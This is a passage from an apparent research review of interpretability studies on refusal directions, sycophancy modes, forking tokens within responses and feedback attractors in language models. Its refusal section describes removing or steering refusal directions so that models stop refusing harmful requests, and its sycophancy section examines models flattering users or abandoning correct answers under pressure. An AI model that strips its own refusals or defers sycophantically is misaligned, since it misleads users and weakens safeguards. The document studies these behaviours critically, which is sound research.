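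Joad and colleagues found such a structure using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to one or a few kinds. Some of the specific features were associated with a style, such as a short reply that the request makes no sense, and others with a subject, such as legal disclaimers. The analysis covers only the token just before the response, so it could miss features that detect a problem at earlier tokens.

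The specific parts seem to affect how the model refuses. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. Gemma cited its own limits in all 25 refusals tested with this second direction. The effect was weaker in the other two models, which still cited safety or ethics most often under the same steering.

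### Finding refusal subspaces quickly

Searching for a cone takes hours on a laptop's graphics processor. In July 2026, Winninger presented a method that takes seconds. It trains a flexible classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The classifier then gives these directions more weight, and the process repeats a few times.

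In the smallest Qwen 3 models, a single direction had a large effect on refusal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing one direction changed the outcome for about a fifth of harmful requests, while removing five changed it for almost three quarters. In the 14-billion-parameter model, most refusals remained even with all five removed. Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. Reasoning may matter as well as size, because a single direction had a large effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is close in size to the 8-billion-parameter model but does not reason before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing a single direction was less reliable in reasoning models and did more damage to their other abilities.

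The extra directions do not clearly form a cone. When Winninger added them one at a time to Qwen 3 8B, only the first reliably caused refusals. The second caused some and then turned the output into nonsense, and the others did almost nothing. The extra directions may represent information that helps identify harmful requests but cannot trigger a refusal alone. Winninger also notes that the implementation may contain an error.

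The number of directions also depends on what counts as refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals that a prompt told the model to make, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion. They call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if adding directions improves control over it up to *t* directions, after which control levels off. By this measure, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both small models they tested, although different methods found different directions that worked comparably well. Even five directions did not give reliable control over the prompted refusals.

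The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues took the first set of directions from activations at the end of a request and the second from activations at the end of a finished response. A model may also decline on command because it follows instructions, without using whatever makes it refuse harmful requests. Other evidence does suggest that models represent different reasons for declining differently. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that in two models, at least 96% of the squared length of the safety-refusal direction lay outside a ten-dimensional subspace for unanswerable questions.

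### From many dimensions to a yes or no

A simple invented model shows how a many-dimensional, graded representation can produce a nearly binary output. Suppose two directions at right angles carry different evidence that the model should decline, and that the log odds of refusal are their sum minus 6:

*L* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 6

| Case | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *L* | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
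| Harmless request | 1 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Harmless request, 6 added to *h*₁ | 7 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Harmless request, 6 added to *h*₂ | 1 | 7 | 2 | 88% |
| Harmful request | 4 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Harmful request, *h*₁ removed | 0 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Borderline request | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

Each of the two directions looks necessary and sufficient for refusal, as does every direction between them, so together they form a two-dimensional cone. They also pass the stricter test of independence, because removing one does not affect the other. Yet the model's decision depends on the sum of two numbers, one for each direction, and this sum can take any value, so the model has no separate internal "refuse" and "comply" states. Several independent mechanisms can therefore contribute to one graded decision. The style of the refusal can vary separately if its wording depends on which number is larger.

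The example cannot explain why Winninger's lesser directions contribute to refusal but do not cause it. The internal process behind a refusal can also vary more than the output does. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two directions turned wrong answers into refusals equally well. One moved the activations towards those of ordinary refusals, while the other mainly produced activity linked to a refusal's opening words.

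Several things make the output look more binary than the sum behind it. The sigmoid flattens differences far from zero, and the first few words of a response tend to determine the rest. Most benchmark requests are also plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so they lie far from the boundary. Scoring rules then count many of the remaining answers as either refusal or compliance.

Repeated sampling provides some evidence that the quantity underlying refusal is graded. Before the first token of a response, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, so every sample of the same request starts from practically the same internal state. If that state settled whether the model would refuse, all the samples would agree. Larsen found that some requests draw both refusals and compliance, which suggests that, near the boundary, the state sets only a probability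 of refusal.

The same argument applies to a reasoning model before its chain of thought. Some prompts split evenly between refusal and full compliance, so the prompt alone had not settled the outcome. The outcome was usually settled by the end of the chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the standard deviation among answers that followed the same chain averaged only 0.003.

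## Sycophancy

Sycophancy has no common form, whereas most refusals are easy to recognise because they state outright that the model will not do the task. A sycophantic model may withdraw a correct answer when a user disputes it without giving a reason, or call a weak short story brilliant when a user shares it. It may also leave out problems it would otherwise point out when a user angrily insists on a bad plan.

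*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts sycophantic behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's claims or responds to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. A model's ranking can reverse depending on which behaviour a benchmark tests. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests validation and indirectness in personal advice.

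One view is that sycophancy is a single trait that varies in strength, so one score or one steering direction can capture it. The other is that several distinct modes produce similar-looking agreement. The second view needs separate evidence for two claims, that sycophancy has several components and that sycophantic behaviour falls into separate groups with few cases in between. The first claim does not imply the second, just as height and weight are different quantities but people do not divide into a tall type and a heavy type.

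People's perceptions of chatbots suggest that sycophancy is partly one trait and partly several. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found three factors in people's ratings: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The factors correlated with each other at 0.27 to 0.62, and there was also evidence of a general factor behind all three.

### Three proposed modes

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, argue for distinct modes inside the model and propose three: an affiliative mode that agrees out of warmth, an ingratiating mode that agrees to win approval, and a conflict-avoidant mode that agrees to escape a confrontation. They do not claim that the model has these motives. For each mode, they wrote one system prompt describing a person with the relevant traits. A baseline prompt described a balanced person who speaks honestly.

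Gemma-2-9B then responded to 948 situations under each of the four prompts. In one situation, a doctor praises a patient who has unspoken worries about her treatment. The model's reply thanked the doctor under all four prompts, but it raised the worries only under the baseline prompt and left them out under the three sycophantic ones.

A linear probe identified which prompt was in use with 100% accuracy on new situations, at every layer examined from layer 14 onward. Given only the text of the responses, GPT-4o-mini identified the right prompt just 57.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57.5%. Guessing would have scored 20%, because this test had five prompts, including an added one that demanded strict accuracy.

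| Mode | Responses GPT-4o-mini identified | Flattery score (0 to 1) | Shift recovered by injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | 48.6% | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Ingratiating | 72.0% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Conflict-avoidant | 18.7% | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The last column comes from an intervention at layer 18. For each mode, Jain and colleagues found the eight directions that best described how its activations differed from the baseline. They then added the average difference along those directions while the model ran under the baseline prompt. For the ingratiating mode, this reproduced 0.98 of the full shift in behaviour. Removing a mode's directions under its own prompt had an effect of less than 7% on their scale. They conclude that sycophancy is a family of distinct modes, that each is represented redundantly, and that most of the differences between them don't show in the text.

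### Does separability show discrete modes?

A probe can separate two behaviours perfectly even when there is no gap between them, and the design here made separation especially easy. Every example of a mode had the same system prompt, and the researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe only had to detect which of four fixed texts was in the context.

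The comparison with the text classifier was also uneven. The researchers trained the probe on about 3,000 labelled examples but only prompted GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, to choose. A text classifier trained on thousands of these responses might have done much better.

Some of the study's figures are hard to interpret, though they seem to be evidence against separate modes. For the same situation, the raw activations under two different personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the prompt's effect is small compared with everything else in the activations. But a small effect can still be consistent, and the similarity was almost as high for one persona in two different situations. Jain and colleagues subtracted the baseline activation for each situation to isolate the prompt's effect.

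Another such figure is the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other group, *b*:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score peaked at only 0.365, at layer 18, where points were on average about 64% as far from their own group as from the nearest other one. Well-separated groups can score this low in many dimensions, because random variation in every dimension adds to both distances and pulls the score down. For round groups with equal spread, a score of 0.365 means that the centres are two or three standard deviations apart in two dimensions, where the groups overlap, but about 12 apart in 50 dimensions, where there is a wide gap. Another measure in the study, which scales the distance between centres by the spread within groups, gave values between 51 and 69 at this layer. The four conditions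 were probably well separated there. By layer 22, a clustering method that looks for dense regions merged the affiliative and conflict-avoidant groups.

All three modes also share a dominant direction, which Jain and colleagues describe as an axis for entering a sycophantic mode. The modes' average shifts from the baseline had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.63 and 0.87. Some similarity is expected because every shift starts from the same baseline. If the baseline and the three modes were all equally far from one another, the cosines would be 0.5. The observed values are all higher, and the affiliative and conflict-avoidant shifts are only about 30 degrees apart. One common tendency with smaller variations describes this pattern at least as well as three separate modes do.

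The modes also share many of their components. Of the 96 attention heads tested, which move information between tokens, 26 mattered more to the affiliative mode than to the other two modes, and none was specific to either of those two.

The interventions do not settle the question either. The 0.98 figure was the highest of five results for the ingratiating mode, and it fell to 0.77 with 32 directions instead of eight. For the other two modes, the standard deviation across situations was above 2, so their averages are unreliable. A small effect from removal is also not good evidence of redundancy. That effect is a percentage of the effect of deleting the layer's whole output, which would damage almost any response, and the persona prompt stayed in the context, where later layers could read it again.

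The researchers varied the number of directions they injected, but not the strength. Injecting half of a mode's shift, or half the shift for each of two modes, would show whether the model has stable intermediate behaviour. They list steering from one mode into another as future work.

### Modes induced by the situation alone

To address the objection that their probe had only learned to recognise persona prompts, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 more scenarios without personas, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral. The scenarios were meant to induce the affiliative mode with a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the ingratiating mode with a chance of recognition or promotion, and the conflict-avoidant mode with a hostile person. A new probe separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy (58 of 60 scenarios) at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22.

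This shows that the separation does not require a persona prompt. But the new probe may have detected distress, reward and hostility in the scenarios, which a model would represent whether or not it then agreed with anyone. The labels record the mode each scenario was meant to induce, so the probe's accuracy does not measure how Gemma responded.

A better test is to apply a probe trained on the persona prompts to these scenarios. Without adjustment, the probe scored 35% at layer 18 and 45% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. Jain and colleagues attribute the failure to an offset, a constant shift that a persona prompt adds to the activations regardless of mode. They removed it by standardising each set of activations using its own mean and spread. Accuracy then rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, the best of the six layers.

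So the two settings have something in common, though perhaps not much. When the test included the neutral scenarios, accuracy at layer 22 was 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. At layer 18, the directions of the modes in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12. The overlap could also come from subject matter, since the conflict-avoidant persona prompt mentions backlash, tension and confrontation, and its matching scenarios contain hostile people.

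Above all, this experiment does not test whether intermediate cases exist, because each scenario had a single intended trigger. A follow-up could combine two triggers, such as an upset friend who can also offer a promotion, and vary the distress and the reward in small steps. If the modes are discrete, the activations should form two groups with few in between. If sycophancy is a blend, they should shift gradually, and single responses should combine reassurance with flattery.

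### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) had already separated kinds of sycophancy without assigning each a persona. The experiments used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model had been shown to answer correctly, and independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response contained praise. Sycophantic agreement repeats a user's false claim, while genuine agreement repeats a true one. The reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5" counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

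In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest effect on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The effect grew steadily with steering strength. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

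These results are good evidence that sycophancy has more than one component. They fit a blend of two tendencies better than switching between them, since agreement and praise can appear in the same reply and researchers can adjust each by degrees.

Another possible explanation for the split between sycophantic and genuine agreement is that later layers may combine a signal for agreement with a signal for truth, since the two differ in whether the repeated claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the split relates to honesty. They also explain that a single "sycophancy" vector works despite the separate components because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each component.

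Whether different kinds of sycophancy have distinct internal representations depends on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to the user on a fact with adopting the user's opinion. The steering directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, steering with two separate vectors reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector. But the researchers kept only responses that were clearly sycophantic or clearly not, which removed the cases most likely to be intermediate.

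### General persona vectors against sycophancy

Vectors for quite different characters can also reduce sycophancy. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from the set that Lu and colleagues had computed to map the Assistant Axis. They compared these with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. In the test, a user stated a philosophical opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched it. The table shows the change in the log odds of the matching answer:

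| Steering vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy on Qwen, and their effects varied widely, which makes the 98% less impressive. Under the sceptic and judge vectors, Qwen still gave the correct answer to all 16 factual claims in a small additional test, so it had not simply become contrarian.

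All the role vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. As with refusal, quite different directions can therefore have a similar effect on the output. Finding several directions does not by itself show that there are several modes. Kelkar and colleagues caution that the directions may still act through the same later mechanism.

The roles also do not fit neatly on a single scale from critical to agreeable. Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator had little effect on sycophancy. Steering it towards a scientist or a contrarian, which are more critical roles, reduced sycophancy, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from those two roles.

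The same experiment shows how a cut-off can hide a gradual change. On Qwen, the sceptic and judge vectors lowered the log odds by similar amounts, 1.82 and 1.70, but the share of sycophantic answers fell by 18.1 and 4.4 percentage points, because an answer counts as changed only when its log odds cross zero.

### Partial deference

The clearest examples of intermediate sycophancy come from ordinary language. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, imagine an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail and whose boss is convinced it will succeed. Saying that it "might not work out but there is still hope" defers to the boss without endorsing the boss's view. To measure this in models, they had judge models estimate the confidence in a claim that a user's message expresses, *v*, and the confidence that the reply expresses, *c*. They then fitted a line in log odds:

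logit(*c*) = α + β logit(*v*)

The Pander Score is 100 times the slope β, averaged over 349 claims. If a model with a score of 20 expresses 20% confidence in a claim when the user seems undecided, it can be expected to express about 31% when the user seems 95% sure. In August 2026, scores for flagship models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70.

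But an average slope cannot distinguish a blend from a mixture. If a fifth of the replies adopted the user's confidence completely and the rest ignored it, the score would also be 20. Telling them apart would require measuring the spread of *c* across repeated replies to the same message. The method also discards replies on which the two judges differ by more than 0.2, which may include many of the ambiguous ones.

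On factual questions, deference to the user may be an ordinary use of information in the prompt rather than a special mode. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, adding that models give the user's word too much weight. Four frontier models adopted a false answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. They deferred to the user about equally when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if deference comes from a mode that seeks the user's approval.

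Shapira and colleagues also selected 1,000 weights in each of two open models for their role in sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that excessive praise for a user's work relies on the same mechanism, which is consistent with agreement and praise being separate behaviours.

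Even giving in to pushback may involve more than one tendency. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked frontier models to judge 240 moral vignettes and then either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without giving one. How easily a model gave in to opinions was almost uncorrelated with how easily it gave in to challenges (the average rank correlation was −0.01). An opposing opinion also changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model had been close to undecided than when its answers had all agreed.

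A constant shift in log odds can produce that pattern, because the sigmoid is steepest near 50%. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the effect of pressure in log odds.

In some conversations, sycophancy looks more like a switch than a blend. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a user replied to a correct answer with "I think the answer is X". OLMo-2 gave way on every question it had been surest about. When the same sentence was part of the original question, post-trained models rarely followed it on the questions they were surest about. The study calls this compliance, since an update based on evidence should depend on how firmly the model held its answer. But a large enough shift in log odds would also overturn every answer, so distinguishing these explanations requires testing weaker pushback. By contrast,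 Qwen2.5 gave way on nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

The internal direction for giving in may appear abruptly as models get larger. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that a usable direction appeared at a threshold instead of improving steadily with size. But with so few models and a yes-or-no standard of usability, a gradual improvement could look much the same.

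A model can also give in with only part of its response. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), strong reasoning models under repeated pushback most often failed by reasoning correctly to the right option and then giving the wrong one as the final answer.

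## Changes of course within a single response

A reasoning model that works out the right option and then names the wrong one changes course at its last step. Other responses change course much earlier, and the text may not show where. Researchers can look for the point by cutting a response off at successive tokens, having the model finish it many times from each one, and counting how the finished versions end. The course is set gradually if the counts shift slightly at every token, and at one or two particular tokens if the counts hardly change anywhere else.

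### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5. The model first wrote a response by always taking the most probable token. At each position the researchers then listed up to ten tokens that the model could have written there, each with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. If *o*(*t*, *w*) is the distribution of final answers after token *w* at position *t*, the outcome distribution at that position is the weighted average

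*o*(*t*) = Σ_w p(*w* | text before *t*) · *o*(*t*, *w*)

To look for abrupt shifts, they measured how far *o*(*t*) had moved from its starting point and fitted straight lines to this distance, allowing breaks between them. A response counted as having a change point if the evidence favoured at least one break over none by more than 9 to 1. Each response took about a million tokens to analyse, so they used only 30 questions for each of seven tasks:

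| Task | Responses with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that chain several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 18% |
| Short stories with two permitted endings | 7% | 27% |
| Keeping track of a coin | 0% | 20% |

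In one HotpotQA response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. At token 34, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. It wrote "Mia", and nearly every continuation after that ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The probability of the final answer rose from about 40% at the first token to 100% at the last. In other responses, the outcome depended on less obvious tokens. In a maths problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by".

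Some movement of this kind is unavoidable. A finished response has one answer, so a model that starts at 50% has to reach 0% or 100% by the end. The martingale property described earlier also implies that, for sampled responses that start at 50%, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average. One jump of 50 percentage points would produce this total, and so would a hundred steps of 5 points. The result is therefore informative because it shows how much of the movement falls on single tokens.

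The survival column estimates the chance of getting through a response without sampling a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution, which means a shift of about 42 points when there are two possible answers. Bigelow and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that most responses are fragile, but the calculation exaggerates the risk. It goes back to the original response after every token, so it counts the same uncertainty many times. If a model is 95% sure of its answer at the start, at most about 11% of its sampled responses can ever reach a point where its confidence in that answer has fallen by 42 points. The coin task had no change points, yet its estimated survival is only 20%, which is hard to believe as a description of ordinary sampling.

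### Smooth stretches between forks

An estimate from thirty continuations is noisy. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so a curve drawn from such estimates fluctuates even when the true share is constant. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per alternative on 100 exam questions, and with 1,000 on two of those questions. They resampled Llama-3-8B at every token and a small DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence.

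Most of the jumpiness disappeared. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as sampling noise should, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations. The outcome distribution was still flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, separated by a few sharp forks. In the analysis of forks, 35 questions had a jump of more than 15 points between neighbouring positions, and 21 had one of more than 20.

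The same study also tested whether both patterns are real by trying to reconstruct the detailed curves from fewer samples. Smoothing without allowing for breaks blurred the forks and made the estimates near them worse. Allowing breaks but forcing each stretch to be flat made the estimates slightly worse. The output probabilities therefore seem both to drift gradually and to jump, and the jumps are larger but rare. Both models were small, and every outcome was a choice among a few lettered options.

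A token at which the model is uncertain is also not necessarily a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports that searches for tokens with a wide spread of alternatives often find choices that make no difference to what follows, such as "company" or "company's". Resampling is therefore needed to tell whether a choice affects the rest of the response.

Small internal changes can be enough to switch a response to a different course. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studied a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that represents how common each word is in general. Reducing its strength from 1 to 0.65 changed a single token in each of three maths solutions, which changed the final answer. In one, the model had written a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. With the direction turned down, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and counted everyone.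 The model had already ranked the better continuations second or third, so a graded change inside the network only had to reorder two close candidates. The three examples were picked to illustrate the effect.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that steering works best at tokens where the outcome is most uncertain. The activations may therefore represent the alternative paths. But a constant shift in log odds would produce the same correlation even if the network processed those tokens no differently from others, because such a shift changes a probability most when it is near one half.

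Some outcomes are largely settled before the first token. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. Before any reasoning, the probes were right more than 90% of the time for both models and both benchmarks tested. Their accuracy dropped during the reasoning and returned to nearly 100% at the end. The predictions at the start and the end agreed in over 80% of cases, so the model may have changed course in up to a fifth. The early accuracy also depends on the test questions, since many requests plainly do or do not need a tool. For the borderline prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the chain of thought determined whether the model refused, but their experiment did not show where in the chain this happened.

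All these outcomes are discrete by design. For example, an answer can be Robin Tunney or Mia Sara, but not a mixture of the two. Resampling can therefore show when a response settles on one of several outcomes, but it cannot detect a blend, which requires a measure on which two tendencies can both be high at once.

### Several personas in one chain of reasoning

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues used such a measure in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026). They took eight stages of problem solving from educational psychology and turned each into a persona: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter, which commits to a final answer. They computed a persona vector for each and projected the activations onto these vectors at every token while four open models answered exam questions. They call the resulting eight curves a polylogue, but say the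 word does not imply separate agents in the model.

On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start of a response and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and the solver active throughout the middle. A judge model also gave each paragraph one label based on its text. The labels followed the same order, but the activation curves were much smoother. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the one model without reasoning training, the explorer direction stayed active even though the text almost never showed exploration.

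This looks like graded overlap inside the model and distinct stages in the text, but the contrast partly results from how they were measured. The judge had to choose one label even if a paragraph explored, solved and checked at once. The curves were averaged over many responses, which can hide sudden changes. The solver and verifier vectors also had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.75, so activity along one shows up along the other even if only one tendency is present. By a standard measure, the eight vectors covered only about two to four independent dimensions.

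It is also doubtful that the vectors track the personas they are named after well. Herrmann and colleagues ranked the personas by activation in each paragraph and checked how high the judge's label ranked. The ranking beat a fixed list, ordered by each label's overall frequency, in only two of the four models. In Qwen it was barely better than chance, possibly because the settings placed its vectors at layer 0, where activations reflect little beyond the current token. Projections onto random directions predicted answer correctness about as well as the persona projections did.

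Steering gives some evidence that at least one of the directions has the intended effect. In a published example, adding the arbiter vector in the fourth paragraph made a DeepSeek model commit to a solution and stop reasoning. Steering several personas at chosen paragraphs raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points in three models, but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

The study also defines a switching rate, the share of tokens at which the strongest persona differs from the strongest at the previous token. This would be a poor test for switches, because even when one projection slowly falls while another slowly rises, the strongest persona changes at a single token, where the curves cross. A better test would measure how long the two projections take to change places in individual responses.

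### Beliefs about a story

A model's reading of someone else's text can also shift by degrees. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was, and they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In one story the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down and rescues them. The happiness rating dropped at the fall, the sadness rating rose when the creatures appeared, and both changes reversed at the rescue.

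Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers compressed the six ratings into two dimensions, happy and sad stories lay at opposite ends, with surprise between them, and each story traced a fairly smooth path, which they call a trajectory through a conceptual belief space. The distances between emotions in the ratings correlated strongly with those in the activations (*r* = 0.92).

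Steering the model towards sadness also raised its anger ratings and lowered its happiness ratings, and the side effects were generally larger for emotions that lay closer together (*r* = 0.65). Graded, overlapping tendencies should produce this pattern. If each emotion were a separate state that switched on independently, there would be no reason for steering towards sadness to raise anger as well.

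The smooth paths are weaker evidence. An average rating of 5 may hide a split between 0 and 10. The map was made with UMAP, which keeps similar points close together and so tends to make paths look continuous. The experiment also took measurements only once per sentence, so it could not show whether a rating changed at a single word. And a model that rates a story as sad is not necessarily in a sad mode. The experiment examined what the model represents about a text, whereas the forking studies examined what it goes on to write.

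### "No", then yes

A model can also contradict itself within a few words. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its answer with "No" and called the equation incorrect. In the next sentence it said the equation was actually correct, and it ended with an apology and a statement that the equation was true.

Marks and colleagues suggest that this apparent switch from one position directly to its opposite comes from two conflicting tendencies. The model has a strong habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but it also represents the Assistant as knowledgeable. They compare the result to an actor who has received contradictory directions and cannot combine them into a believable character.

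In the terms used here, that is a failed blend. Both tendencies contribute to the token scores throughout, but their weights depend on the position in the sentence. As an invented example, suppose the habit adds 5 to the log odds of "No" as a first word and knowledge of arithmetic subtracts 3. The answer then begins with "No" 88% of the time. In the next sentence, the habit has no effect, so knowledge alone sets the log odds of a wrong statement at −3, a probability of about 5%. Neither tendency has switched on or off. In a successful blend, such as the grumbling but polite food truck owner, both tendencies can shape the same sentence. A yes or no can't express both, so they appear one after the other.

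A mixture of a contrarian mode and a knowledgeable mode fits the answer less well. Sampled text normally commits a model to one mode, so after beginning with "No", Haiku should have gone on to defend it, but it corrected itself instead. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* describes this kind of commitment as a difference between models and people. A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story will correct the slip, whereas a model might change the story to fit.

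Resampling the response from just after "No" could distinguish between the explanations, which a single published answer cannot do. If almost every continuation ended by calling the equation true, the model was very likely to reach that answer despite its first sentence. If half the continuations defended the "No", the model could have either corrected itself or not, just as it could have chosen either Robin or Mia.

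### Feedback without sampling

In ordinary generation, it is hard to say whether a jump comes from the network or from the sampling. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the sampling. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model. It reads a fixed prompt followed by one slot, which holds a list of 896 numbers **x**. From these it computes a probability *p*ᵢ for every token. The average of the tokens' input vectors **e**ᵢ, weighted by those probabilities, then replaces the content of the slot:

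**x**(next) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(**x**) **e**ᵢ

This loop is deterministic and applies the same rule at every step. Reading off the most probable token at each step turns its behaviour into text. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of steering along a direction computed from philosophical and neutral sentences.

At some settings the loop settles into an attractor, a cycle that repeats a phrase forever. At other settings it is chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that tiny differences between two runs grow until the runs have nothing in common.

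Some combinations of temperature and steering have more than one attractor. At one combination, the model writes "is it is it" if it starts near one cycle and repeats "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph if it starts near another. At a nearby combination, Jones proved, with computer-checked bounds on every calculation, that both cycles exist and attract nearby states. In a wider scan, about 20% of combinations had attractors from both families. The attractors at a given combination are separate stable states in the strict sense, because only the starting point differs.

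Attractors can also vanish abruptly. At a temperature of about 0.77, the "is it" cycle exists as long as the steering vector is shorter than about 6.28% of a typical activation. Near this threshold, one round of the cycle changes the distance *u* from the critical point according to

*u*(next) = *u* + *a*ε + *bu*²

where ε is the amount of steering beyond the threshold, and *a* and *b* are negative constants that Jones calculated from the network. Below the threshold ε is negative, so the last two terms cancel at two values of *u*. One is the stable cycle and the other is an unstable partner. At the threshold the two meet, and above it the terms can no longer cancel, so no cycle remains.

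Just above the threshold, however, each round moves *u* only slightly, so the loop keeps writing "is it" for a while before its behaviour changes. The loop took 14 rounds to cross this region when the steering was 0.0001 above the threshold and 144 rounds when it was 0.000003 above. A sudden change in the set of stable states can therefore look like a slow change in behaviour, or like hysteresis if an experimenter lowers the steering again before the loop has left the region.

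Stable text does not guarantee a stable state either. Jones found 182 chaotic settings along one line, and in 65 of them the most probable token repeated in a perfect cycle for all 2,000 steps. The token probabilities kept changing without ever repeating, but never by enough to break the cycle.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary text. Jones describes sampled generation with a growing context as a different system. The loop retains only what is in its one slot, whereas a chatbot can draw on everything written so far. Sampling also adds randomness at every step, which could move a model out of an attractor that would hold it in the loop. The attractors are also repeated phrases, which have little in common with personas. Steering along random directions made the loop chaotic at 8% to 13% of settings, compared with 7% for the philosophy direction, so the direction's meaning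 seems to matter little for whether chaos occurs.

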